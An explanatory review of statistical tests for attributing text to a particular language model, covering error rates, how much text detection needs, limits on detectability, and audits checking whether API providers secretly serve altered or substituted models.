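# Statistical tests for whether text came from a specific language model, and how much text they need

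## What a test of textual origin decides, and how evidence grows with length

A test of textual origin is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a text came from a particular language model or from a model derived from it by further training. This is a narrower question than whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It comes up when a developer suspects that another company's chat service runs on a copy of its model, or when a university has banned one system and wants to know whether a student used it. Somebody may lose a contract or a degree over the result, so the accuser needs to know how often the test wrongly attributes a text to the model and how much text it needs to be useful.

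Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, framed the detection of machine text as hypothesis testing when GPT-2 was still a leading model. Much of the later work uses the same framing but differs on where the evidence should come from.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a prompt and the text it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position.

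Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, illustrate next-word sampling with made-up numbers. After "The sun", a model might assign a probability of 0.40 to "is", 0.25 to "was", 0.20 to "also", 0.10 to "shines" and the remaining 0.05 to everything else. If the model samples "also", the probability that "rises" comes next is 0.88, because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

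Entropy measures how unpredictable such a distribution is. For probabilities p(w) over the tokens w, it is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The distribution after "The sun" has an entropy of about 1.4 nats, and the one after "The sun also" about 0.5. Positions with low entropy tend to say little about authorship. A person who knows the novel would write "rises" too.

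### Hypotheses, errors and p-values

A hypothesis test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, such as "this text has nothing to do with model A". The competing claim is the alternative hypothesis. The tester rejects the null only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. To judge this, the tester computes a single number from the text, the test statistic, chosen so that large values count against the null. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

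Two rates describe the quality of a test. The false-positive rate is how often the test rejects a true null, which here means attributing text to a model that did not produce it. Power is how often the test rejects a false null at a fixed false-positive rate. Both are needed, because a test can reach perfect power by flagging every text, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging none. If the p-value is valid, rejecting only when it is 0.001 or less keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.001.

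A p-value of 0.001 means that if model A did not write the text, the test would give a result this low about one time in a thousand. If an examiner tests 10,000 essays, none of which model A wrote, about ten will have p-values of 0.001 or below, so the p-value is not the probability that model A did not write a given text.

The null hypothesis also determines what a rejection is evidence for. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the null that a human wrote the text, so a rejection is evidence that some language model wrote it, not that a particular one did. A test that attributes text to model A needs a null that includes other models as well as humans.

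### The likelihood ratio and the rate of evidence

Suppose for a moment that only two sources are possible, model A and some source B, and that the tester knows exactly what probability each gives to any text x. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = A(x) / B(x)

and it is large when the text is much more probable under A. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that nothing beats this ratio. Their lemma covers all tests of the null "B wrote it" with a given false-positive rate α. The most powerful of them rejects when Λ(x) > c, where the tester sets the threshold c to make the false-positive rate equal to α.

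The lemma holds however the tokens depend on one another, but it requires both distributions in full, and a tester seldom has them. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) addresses this by averaging over the unknown quantities, with weights fixed in advance, and applying the lemma to the average. The resulting test has the greatest possible power on average over those weights, but not necessarily against each particular model.

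Independence enters with the question of how fast evidence builds up. Assume that every token is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, a(w) for model A and b(w) for source B. Real text is not like this, as the sun example shows, but the assumption gives clean formulas. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes a sum with one term for each token:

log Λ = Σ log( a(xᵢ) / b(xᵢ) )

When A wrote the text, the average size of a term is

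D(A‖B) = Σ a(w) log( a(w) / b(w) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(A‖B) is the average evidence for A per token of text from A. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(B‖A), the average evidence for B per token of text from B, can have a different value.

The Chernoff–Stein result turns the divergence into an error rate. Hold the false-positive rate fixed and let the number of tokens n grow. The probability that the best test misses a text from A then shrinks like

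exp( −n · D(B‖A) )

with the null source written first. Varshney and colleagues state the result with human text as the null and a model's output as the alternative, for independent tokens that all follow the same distribution. A limiting divergence per token takes its place for some kinds of dependent text.

### Two growth laws

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between the statistic and its expected value under the null. Each token from A shifts the total slightly in the same direction on average, so the expected shift grows in proportion to n, the number of tokens. Random variation between tokens partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total grows only as √n. The z-score is the shift divided by this standard deviation, so it grows as √n, and doubling it takes four times as much text.

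As the text gets longer, the p-value shrinks much faster than the z-score grows. The area of a bell curve beyond a large z is about exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Since z² grows in proportion to n, the logarithm of the p-value falls roughly in proportion to n, and doubling the text roughly squares the p-value. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015), an essay by a statistics teacher, derives both relationships for the simple case of a sample mean. If the true mean is μ and the standard deviation of one observation is σ, the z-score grows as √n · μ/σ and the p-value shrinks exponentially at a rate of ½(μ/σ)² per observation.

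The essay mainly criticizes people for reading small p-values as signs of large effects. With enough data, even a trivial difference can reach any level of significance. A tiny p-value for a long text may therefore reflect a very slight statistical trace.

*Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability* (Wills, Knill and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise formula for n repeated trials with two outcomes. The negative logarithm of the exact p-value is n times the KL divergence (computed from the observed frequencies), plus ½ log n, minus a term that approaches a constant. For long texts, the part proportional to n is much larger than the rest, so the evidence grows roughly in proportion to length.

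### A worked example

Suppose a language has only two words. Model A writes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, while source B writes each with probability 0.5. The null hypothesis is that B wrote the text, but A actually wrote it.

Each first word adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each second word adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. For a text of given length the ratio therefore depends only on how many first words there are, and the best possible test simply counts them. The KL divergence is

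D(A‖B) = 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 nats per token

Under the null, the count of first words in n tokens has a mean of 0.5n and a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Text from A contains 0.6n first words on average, so its typical z-score is 0.1n / 0.5√n, or 0.2√n. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a z-score of 3.09. A typical text from A reaches that score at about 240 tokens, where √n is about 15.5. At that length, A produces 144 first words on average, compared with 120 expected from B.

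The count in A's own texts averages 144, with a standard deviation of √(0.24n), or 7.6 words at this length. About half of these texts fall short of 144 and so give a p-value above 0.001. A tester who requires a p-value of 0.001 or lower will miss them. One text in ten gives a p-value above 0.03.

To catch nine texts in ten, A's average count has to clear the threshold by 1.28 of A's standard deviations:

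0.6n − 1.28 · √(0.24n) = 0.5n + 3.09 · 0.5√n

Dividing by √n and collecting terms gives 0.1√n ≈ 2.17, so n is about 470. Moving from a median p-value of 0.001 to 90% power at 0.001 nearly doubles the bill. The same arithmetic, which approximates the count by a bell curve, gives these figures for other lengths:

| Tokens | Typical z-score | Median p-value | Power at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.2 | 0.014 | 18% |
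| 240 | 3.1 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 480 | 4.4 | 0.000006 | 91% |
| 960 | 6.2 | 0.0000000003 | 99.9% |

The third column roughly follows the squaring rule. At 480 tokens the median is 0.000006, whereas squaring the 240-token median would give 0.000001.

The number of tokens needed also depends strongly on how different the two sources are. If A used the first word with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, the gap between the two sources' probabilities would halve, but the divergence would fall to a quarter of its value, 0.005 nats. The test would then need about 1,900 tokens for the same 90% power, four times as many.

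### A low median is not a reliable test

Papers on textual origin often report a median p-value, which is easy to confuse with the significance level at which the test works reliably. The median equals the chosen level exactly when power is 50%, so a test with a median p-value of 0.001 misses half of true cases at the 0.001 level. *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* (Katki, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) gives the general relation between median p-value and power for studies in genetics, where the same confusion arises. A study with 80% power at the 0.05 level, which misses one true case in five, has a median p-value of 0.0051, about a tenth of that level.

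The power of the test also depends on how much the p-value varies between samples. Lambert and Hall (1982), in *Asymptotic Lognormality of P-Values*, showed that under suitable conditions the logarithm of the p-value is approximately normally distributed for large samples, and that the power depends on both its mean and its standard deviation. In the two-word example, the formula of Wills and colleagues gives the logarithm a standard deviation of about 3.1 nats at 240 tokens, so a change of one standard deviation in either direction changes the p-value by a factor of about 20. The mean grows with n and the standard deviation only with √n, so with enough text the spread becomes small relative to the mean.

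Results from real tests can vary much more than those in the toy example. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 640-token samples of text from OLMo 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The median approximate p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06, so at least a quarter of the trials missed even the lenient 0.05 threshold. The researchers attribute some of this variation to having only two comparison models.

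The Chernoff–Stein formula can also give a misleading error rate when applied to short texts. In the two-word example, D(B‖A) is also about 0.020, so at 470 tokens exp(−n · D(B‖A)) is roughly 0.00007. The actual chance of missing a text from A is 0.1, more than a thousand times larger. The formula describes the limit of very long texts and ignores terms that grow more slowly than n, which have a large effect at a few hundred tokens with a strict threshold. The KL divergence is useful for comparing the lengths required for different pairs of sources, but it gives a poor estimate of the length itself.

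### Which claim is the null

In the worked example, the null hypothesis was that A did not write the text. A tester could instead make "A wrote it" the null and reject it when there are too few first words. The test would need about the same number of tokens (about 460 for 90% power at the 0.001 level), but a rejection would now be evidence that A did not write the text, and a false positive would be a rejection of text that A did write.

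The choice of null needs to be stated because a short text may not provide enough evidence to reject either one. Suppose a 50-token text contains 28 first words. The p-value is 0.24 under the null that B wrote it and 0.33 under the null that A wrote it, so the test rejects neither. The second result is only a lack of evidence against A and doesn't confirm that A wrote the text.

When a test is used to support an accusation, the natural null hypothesis is that the suspect's model or text is unrelated to A. Radvand and colleagues justify this choice by the presumption of innocence. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a version in which the suspect's model or text is statistically independent of the training run that produced A. A model fine-tuned from A, meaning trained further on new data, is not independent of that run, so derivatives count as related to A.

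The opposite null suits a customer who pays for A and wants to check that the service is running it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the null that a commercial service and a trusted reference copy produce the same distribution of replies. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test of this kind, which ranks a reply from the service against a batch of typically 100 from a local copy. If the two are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. A customer who gets a false positive may accuse an honest provider of tampering, and is likely to miss real tampering if the test has low power.

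Each null hypothesis has its own difficulty. "Same as A" is so precise that, by the growth laws, a sensitive enough test will, given enough text, reject it over differences nobody cares about, such as a slight change in numerical precision. "Unrelated to A" covers every human writer and every other model, and the tester cannot compute B(x) for all of them. The tester can instead assume that any other source differs from A by some minimum amount, as Radvand and colleagues do for their false-positive guarantee. Another option is to use something random that has influenced only A, such as the shuffled order of its training data or a secret key. Text unrelated to A cannot depend on that randomness, so the tester gets a null distribution without modeling human prose.

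### What the tester can see

With full access to probabilities, the tester can see model A's next-token distribution at every position of a text. Anyone can do this for a model with downloadable weights. Some providers of closed models also return token probabilities. Radvand and colleagues list OpenAI, Cohere and Google as doing so for at least some models, and Anthropic's Claude API as not doing so. When the probabilities aren't available, a tester can estimate them by sampling the next token many times. In most of the settings Radvand and colleagues studied, a thousand samples per position worked nearly as well as the exact probabilities.

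Tests also differ in how much access the tester has to the suspect. In the query setting, the tester can send prompts to the suspected model and read its replies or probabilities. In the text-only setting, which Kuditipudi and colleagues call observational, the tester has some text but does not know the prompt behind it. For example, a developer who suspects that a social media account is running on its model may have full access to the model but only old posts from the account. The text-only setting is harder because the tester is limited to existing text, whereas a tester who can query the suspected model can always make it produce more.

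### Sources of evidence

Tests based on token probabilities measure how predictable a text is to model A, then compare that with how predictable A's own writing would be, or with how predictable the same text is to a rival model. Tests that compare samples collect replies from the suspected model and from a reference, as Gao and colleagues do, and measure the distance between the two collections. Models tend to remember recent training examples better than early ones, so tests based on training order look for a correlation between the suspected model's behaviour and the random order in which A was trained on its data. Watermark tests look for a signal that the provider planted with a secret key during generation. In the framework that *FissionGuard* (2026) uses, every token yields its own p-value, because the test statistic has a known distribution in unwatermarked text, regardless of the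 model's probabilities.

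## The argument that better models become undetectable

Developers train language models to predict human text. A test of origin needs some statistical difference between a model's text and the alternatives, so no test could distinguish a perfect imitation of human writing from the real thing. Sceptics conclude that detection gets harder as models improve and must eventually fail. Most of the literature on this argument is about telling machine text from human text, with the null hypothesis that a human wrote it. Only some of the argument's steps apply to telling one model from another.

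### Perplexity and the error exponent

Varshney and colleagues gave the argument a precise form in 2020. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of a model's text. The cross-entropy H(P,Q) is the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to human text, which is the quantity that developers minimize in basic training. It has two parts:

H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

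H(P) is the entropy of human language, which no model can reduce. The other part is the KL divergence that governs the error rate of the best test. By the Chernoff–Stein result, the probability of missing a machine text of n tokens therefore shrinks like

exp( −n · (H(P,Q) − H(P)) )

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a model with lower perplexity is harder to detect. Suppose human text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token. A model with a cross-entropy of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20 and exceeds that entropy by 0.5 nats per token. A better model with a cross-entropy of 2.6 has a perplexity of about 13 and exceeds it by only 0.1, so it takes five times as much text for the exponent to reach the same size.

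The formula assumes that the software samples from the same distribution Q that the developer scored on human text. Chat models get further training that changes how they write, so low perplexity in the original model doesn't guarantee that the chat model's replies look human. Varshney and colleagues also tried to bound the exponent for the best model in a certain class, but that result depends on an inequality they only conjecture.

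### The bound from total variation

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that needs no assumption about independent tokens. It uses the total variation distance,

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. The distance is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. It is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. A detector flags some set of texts, so its power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, puts the same limit in terms of errors. If human and machine authorship are equally likely beforehand, even an ideal detector is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% when TV is 0.1.

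Most detectors give each text a score, and the user picks a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, often written AUROC, is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, integrating that ceiling gives

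AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. The limit is stricter when false accusations must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 and the same TV, a test can have a power of at most 10.1%, and a power of 90% requires a TV of at least 0.899.

Better detectors cannot get around this. But the sceptical conclusion follows only if TV shrinks as models improve and the amount of text stays fixed.

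### More text makes the distance larger

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, attacked the second of these assumptions. Someone investigating a suspected bot account on Twitter can collect many posts, and the relevant distance is then the one between whole collections. For n independent samples it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = 1 − exp( −nC + o(n) )

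Here C is the Chernoff information, which is positive unless the two sources are identical, and o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. Any fixed gap between the sources is therefore detectable with enough samples.

In the earlier two-word example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for the first word, the total variation for a single token is exactly 0.1. For longer texts, a bell-curve approximation gives:

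| Tokens | Total variation | Bound on AUROC | AUROC of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 120 | 0.73 | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| 240 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 480 | 0.97 | 0.9996 | 0.999 |

AUROC is a poor guide to whether a test can support an accusation. At 240 tokens it is 0.987, close to the maximum of 1, but a test at the 0.001 level misses half of A's texts at that length.

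Chakraborty and colleagues also calculated how many samples are enough. If the total variation for one sample is δ and the target area is ε, the required number is of the order of

(1/δ²) · log( 1/(1 − ε) )

Their proof also gives a constant, which works out to about 370 samples for δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.95. Each sample is a sentence or a whole text, not a token, so 370 texts of 300 tokens would total about 110,000 tokens. The constant is somewhat too low, because the proof assumes that the best test always reaches the upper bound on the area. In the first row of the table, for example, the best test's area is 0.55 and the bound is 0.595. The best test's area is always at least ½ + TV/2, and using this lower bound in the same proof gives about 600 samples. The number of samples still scales as 1/δ².

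That dependence is a worst case. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives inequalities that put the necessary number of samples between the order of 1/TV and the order of 1/TV². The squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², determines where in that range the number falls, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the requirement as roughly one over this quantity. A rare but unmistakable habit takes much less text to detect than a slight preference that runs through everything a model writes. Suppose a model spends one token in ten on a word that no human ever writes. The total variation per token is again 0.1, but 22 tokens are enough to detect the model nine times in ten with no false positives. The two-word example needed about 470 tokens for the same power at the 0.001 level.

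The main theorem assumes that the samples are independent and come from one distribution, but sentences from the same essay don't meet this assumption. A second theorem allows dependence within groups of samples and adds a term for its strength, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. But this term grows with the number of samples. With δ = 0.1 and sentences in groups of ten, the theorem guarantees detection only if ρ is below about 0.06. Detection may well work above that level, but the proof doesn't establish it.

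The experiments support the general point. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% on single texts and 97% on pairs of independent texts from the same source. The increase in the estimated ceiling from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences is less convincing. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so even two collections by the same writer would appear almost completely different.

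### Whether the gap is closing

As Schnell points out, the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues consider sources that get closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider adding evidence while a difference remains. If the total variation per sample falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the required number of samples rises by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. A teacher with one short essay can't ask for 600 more. Schnell contrasts this situation with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which the interrogator can keep asking questions and base each one on the previous answers.

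The argument relies heavily on the assumption that better models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive and support it with two experiments. First, they trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, and the distance to the true distribution fell as size increased. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text they were trained on, merging the vocabulary into five groups of tokens to make the distances computable, and found that the larger models were closer. However, merging tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the real distances could be far larger.

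*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the argument stronger theoretical support. It proves that minimizing next-token loss in a sufficiently large recurrent network produces a model that no detector of limited size can tell from its training distribution by reading k tokens at a time. It also shows that any such detector's advantage, meaning the difference between how often it flags the two sources, is at most √(kd/2), where d is the KL divergence per token. In the two-word example d is about 0.02, so a single token gives an advantage of at most 0.1, which matches the total variation. For this bound to guarantee an advantage below 0.1 over 500 tokens, d would have to be below 0.00004 nats. The theorem shows that training can achieve this, but its bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with k. It is hard to draw practical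 conclusions from this about whole essays, or about chat models that have had further training.

Measurements on recent models go against the sceptics so far. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With plain prompts, the detectors missed at most 1% of the machine passages. One of them, Pangram, caught all 297 and flagged none of the 495 human passages. Power minus the false-positive rate can't exceed TV, so these results put the TV between the two kinds of passage close to 1. When the prompts included five passages by a particular author and asked the models to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10–18% of the machine passages overall and 24–29% in scientific writing. Pangram's results still imply a TV of around 0.9 at this length.

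In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from 2023 to 2026 write texts, mostly of 150–300 words, and asked each model to judge which texts were human. Newer models' texts were harder to detect, as the sceptics predict, but detection improved much more, from an average accuracy of 52.0% for the oldest generation of judges to 93.7% for the newest. The models had no consistent advantage in recognizing their own writing as machine text.

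An opponent can also shrink the gap deliberately. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated paraphrasing, guided by samples of human writing, can bring machine text closer to a human target at a geometric rate. The main result assumes a simple mathematical form for human writing, which real writers may not follow. If that assumption holds even roughly, the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues is somewhat weaker, because a modest number of extra rewrites could cut the distance tenfold, and the tester would then need at least about ten times as many texts. Providers can widen the gap with a watermark, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their bound can then be close to 1.

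### One model against another

The total variation bound and the growth of the distance with more samples hold for any two distributions, so they also apply when the null hypothesis is that a rival model wrote the text. The premise that models get closer to human text as they improve applies only in part. If two models are each within a distance t of human text, they are within 2t of each other, so models that imitated human text perfectly would also be indistinguishable from each other. But two models can predict human text equally well and still write differently.

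Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, calculate what happens as two models' losses converge, where loss is the cross-entropy on human text. They use a sequential test, which reads human text one token at a time, adds up the log-likelihood ratio of the two models and stops once the total crosses a threshold. If the test may favor the wrong model with probability α, the expected number of tokens is

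E[N] = (1 − 2α) · log( (1 − α)/α ) / ΔL

where ΔL is the difference in loss per token. For α = 5% the numerator is 2.65 nats. A difference of 0.1 nats then takes about 27 tokens on average, 0.01 takes 265 and 0.001 takes 2,650. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the middle figure to about 690.

Under their model of diminishing returns to computing power, ΔL shrinks over time. By their formula for loss, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has a loss about 0.06 nats lower than one trained with 10²⁴, a difference that takes 43 tokens to establish. At 10²⁹ operations, the same tenfold advantage lowers the loss by only 0.015 nats, which takes about 180 tokens to establish.

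These counts are for deciding which model predicts human text better, not which model wrote a text. Suppose humans use the two words of the toy language equally often, while model A uses the first with probability 0.6 and model B uses it with probability 0.4. Both models have the same loss on human text, so ΔL is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of tokens. But text from A favors A over B by 0.081 nats per token, so a sequential test of authorship with 5% errors would need only about 33 tokens. The two questions have the same answer if A reproduces human text exactly. Otherwise, converging losses are weak evidence that models are becoming hard to tell apart.

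*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates the divergence between models more directly, from the probabilities that 1,018 models assign to 10,000 passages averaging 972 bytes. Between Llama 3 8B and a lightly fine-tuned version, the estimate is about 7 nats per passage. A sequential test that requires 2.65 nats would then need roughly 90 tokens, assuming four bytes per token. Between Llama 3 8B and what appears to be a re-uploaded copy, the estimate is 0.003 nats, and the same test would need more than 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek's 7B base model is 914 nats from the nearest model by another developer. That figure is too large to take literally, because the method assumes that both models closely approximate the source of the passages, but it suggests that separately trained models remain far apart.

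A near-copy of model A is a serious obstacle for a customer who wants to know whether a service has slightly changed A. It matters much less to a developer looking for unauthorized copies, because a copy that no test can distinguish from A still counts as a derivative of A. The developer needs A to differ from unrelated models, and better imitation of human text would remove that difference only if those models converged on the same distribution as A.

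## Tests that compare samples from two sources

A provider can cut costs by serving a compressed copy of the model a customer paid for, or a cheaper model, and a single reply will rarely reveal the substitution. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy, send the same prompts to it and to the service, and compare the two collections of replies. This is a two-sample test, and its null hypothesis is that both collections come from the same distribution. The test doesn't need probabilities from the service, which usually returns only text, but the customer has to choose the prompts, so the method belongs to the query setting.

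### The kernel test

Gao and colleagues call this problem Model Equality Testing. Let P be the distribution of the trusted copy's replies and Q that of the service's. Their statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The discrepancy combines three average scores:

MMD = (two replies from P) + (two replies from Q) − 2 × (one reply from each)

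If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. It is positive when, on average, replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source.

The preferred kernel, named after the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With this kernel, the discrepancy is the sum, over every position and every token, of the squared difference between the two sources' probabilities. In the earlier two-word language, A writes the first word with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. For one-word replies, the formula gives 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, which is 0.1² + 0.1².

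Because this kernel treats each position separately, it misses differences that appear only in how words combine across positions. Suppose one source writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both words have probability 0.5 at both positions in both sources, so the discrepancy is zero, even though the two sources never write the same text. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because more thorough kernels need more data. A kernel that counts only identical replies can distinguish any two distributions given enough samples, but long replies are rarely identical, so a small sample contains almost no matches.

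The tester can get a p-value for the discrepancy with the permutation method, which pools the two collections, repeatedly shuffles the labels that say which reply came from where, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. If the null is true, the labels are arbitrary, so the real arrangement should look like any other shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, the tester can't establish a p-value much below 0.001. The method treats each reply as one observation, so it doesn't matter how the tokens within a reply depend on one another.

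For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead drew both collections from the trusted copy 1,000 times to see how large the discrepancy gets by chance. This takes much more text from the trusted copy than permutation does, but it can give the test more power. Permutation produced the same trends.

### What ten replies per prompt can detect

The main experiment used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts, and each reply had at most 50 tokens. An average of ten replies per prompt gave 250 replies, or up to 12,500 tokens, from each source. At the 0.05 significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models, including watermarked models and quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory.

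The median doesn't show how much the test's power varied between models. At this sample size, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit copy only 8% of the time. It detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, the previous version, 79% of the time, and a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B just 12% of the time.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test detected it more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples (42 optimization steps), even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Replacing the whole model was even easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected swaps with 100% power, except between some pairs within the Llama family, where power was around 75%.

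### Auditing commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, covering four Llama models served by nine companies. Many people regard 16-bit weights as a faithful version of the 32-bit originals, so the null hypothesis was that the endpoint matched either version. A null that allows several distributions is called composite. They tested each endpoint against both versions and rejected the null only if both p-values were below 0.01. An endpoint that matches one of the versions fails the comparison with that version at most 1% of the time, so the combined rule wrongly rejects it at most 1% of the time.

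The researchers ran each test ten times and counted an endpoint as failing if at least half of the runs rejected the null hypothesis. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI.

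A failed audit shows that the distribution is different, but the answers aren't necessarily worse. In a comparison of providers on a coding benchmark, the discrepancy in distribution explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were.

### Cheaper audits and partial substitution

A provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times and route those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending the service each prompt only once. The test uses 100 real user prompts and collects one reply to each from the service and 100 from a trusted local copy of the model. It scores each reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens fall, then ranks the service's reply among the 100 local ones. As in *DiFR*, the ranks should spread evenly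 if the models are the same, and the standard Cramér–von Mises test measures any departure from this.

The service has to produce at most 3,000 tokens, and the local copy up to 300,000. With the same number of paid requests, the rank test outperformed the kernel test on most of the altered models. Its power against 4-bit copies was 39–64%, averaged over every possible share of replies that the provider might substitute. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

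Detecting only that a service has changed takes far less text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. They then set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the software always picks the top token. A tiny change in the weights can then break the tie, so that one of the two answers no longer appears.

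One method takes 50 reference samples for each of five prompts and later checks for changes with three new samples per prompt, or 15 tokens in all. On deliberately altered models, it had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the kernel test at the same cost. Researchers used the method to monitor 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in a provider's public changelog.

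Taking so few samples makes false alarms likely on any single check. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will all show the same token a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over prompts, and in the live study they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) also uses single tokens, but to identify a model rather than to detect a change. It relies on language models being poor at generating random output. When asked for a random number, each model has its own set of numbers that it produces most often.

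A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which is particularly hard to detect with the kernel test. If one reply in ten comes from the cheaper model, every difference in token probabilities shrinks to a tenth, and the MMD, a sum of squares, shrinks to a hundredth. When both sources are the same model, the random error in the estimated MMD falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of replies. The tester therefore needs about a hundred times as many replies as for full substitution.

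Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead count very surprising replies. They score how surprising each reply is under the advertised model, after adjusting for the temperature that best fits the whole batch. The tester can compute the necessary probabilities on a local copy of the model. In a batch of 200 replies from an honest service, the count rarely exceeds a threshold between five and eight, depending on the model and the type of request. The test's power ranged from 33% to 100% when a tenth of the replies came from the most closely studied substitutes. When replies were long, it almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release.

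| Test | Null hypothesis | Text needed from the service | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Same distribution as the trusted copy | 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | Median power 77% at the 0.05 level |
| Rank test | Same distribution as the trusted copy | 100 replies of up to 30 tokens | Average power 39–64% against 4-bit copies |
| Near-tied prompts | No change since the reference samples | 15 single tokens | AUROC 0.9 |
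| Count of strange replies | Advertised model under some legitimate settings | 200 replies of up to 30 or 400 tokens | Power 33–100% with 10% substitution by the main substitutes |

The last column can't be used to rank the tests, because each was tried on different alterations. Mei and colleagues, of TokenRhythm Technologies, compared their own method with adapted versions of the kernel and rank tests. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, both older tests had zero power, but Mei and colleagues had calibrated them against a much wider null than they were designed for.

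### When "same model" is the default

All of these audits take as their null hypothesis that the service is honest, so a pass doesn't prove that it runs the advertised model. A provider serving the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B would pass the kernel test 92% of the time, so a pass would be almost no evidence against that substitution. To interpret a pass, the customer needs to know the test's power against the substitution they are worried about.

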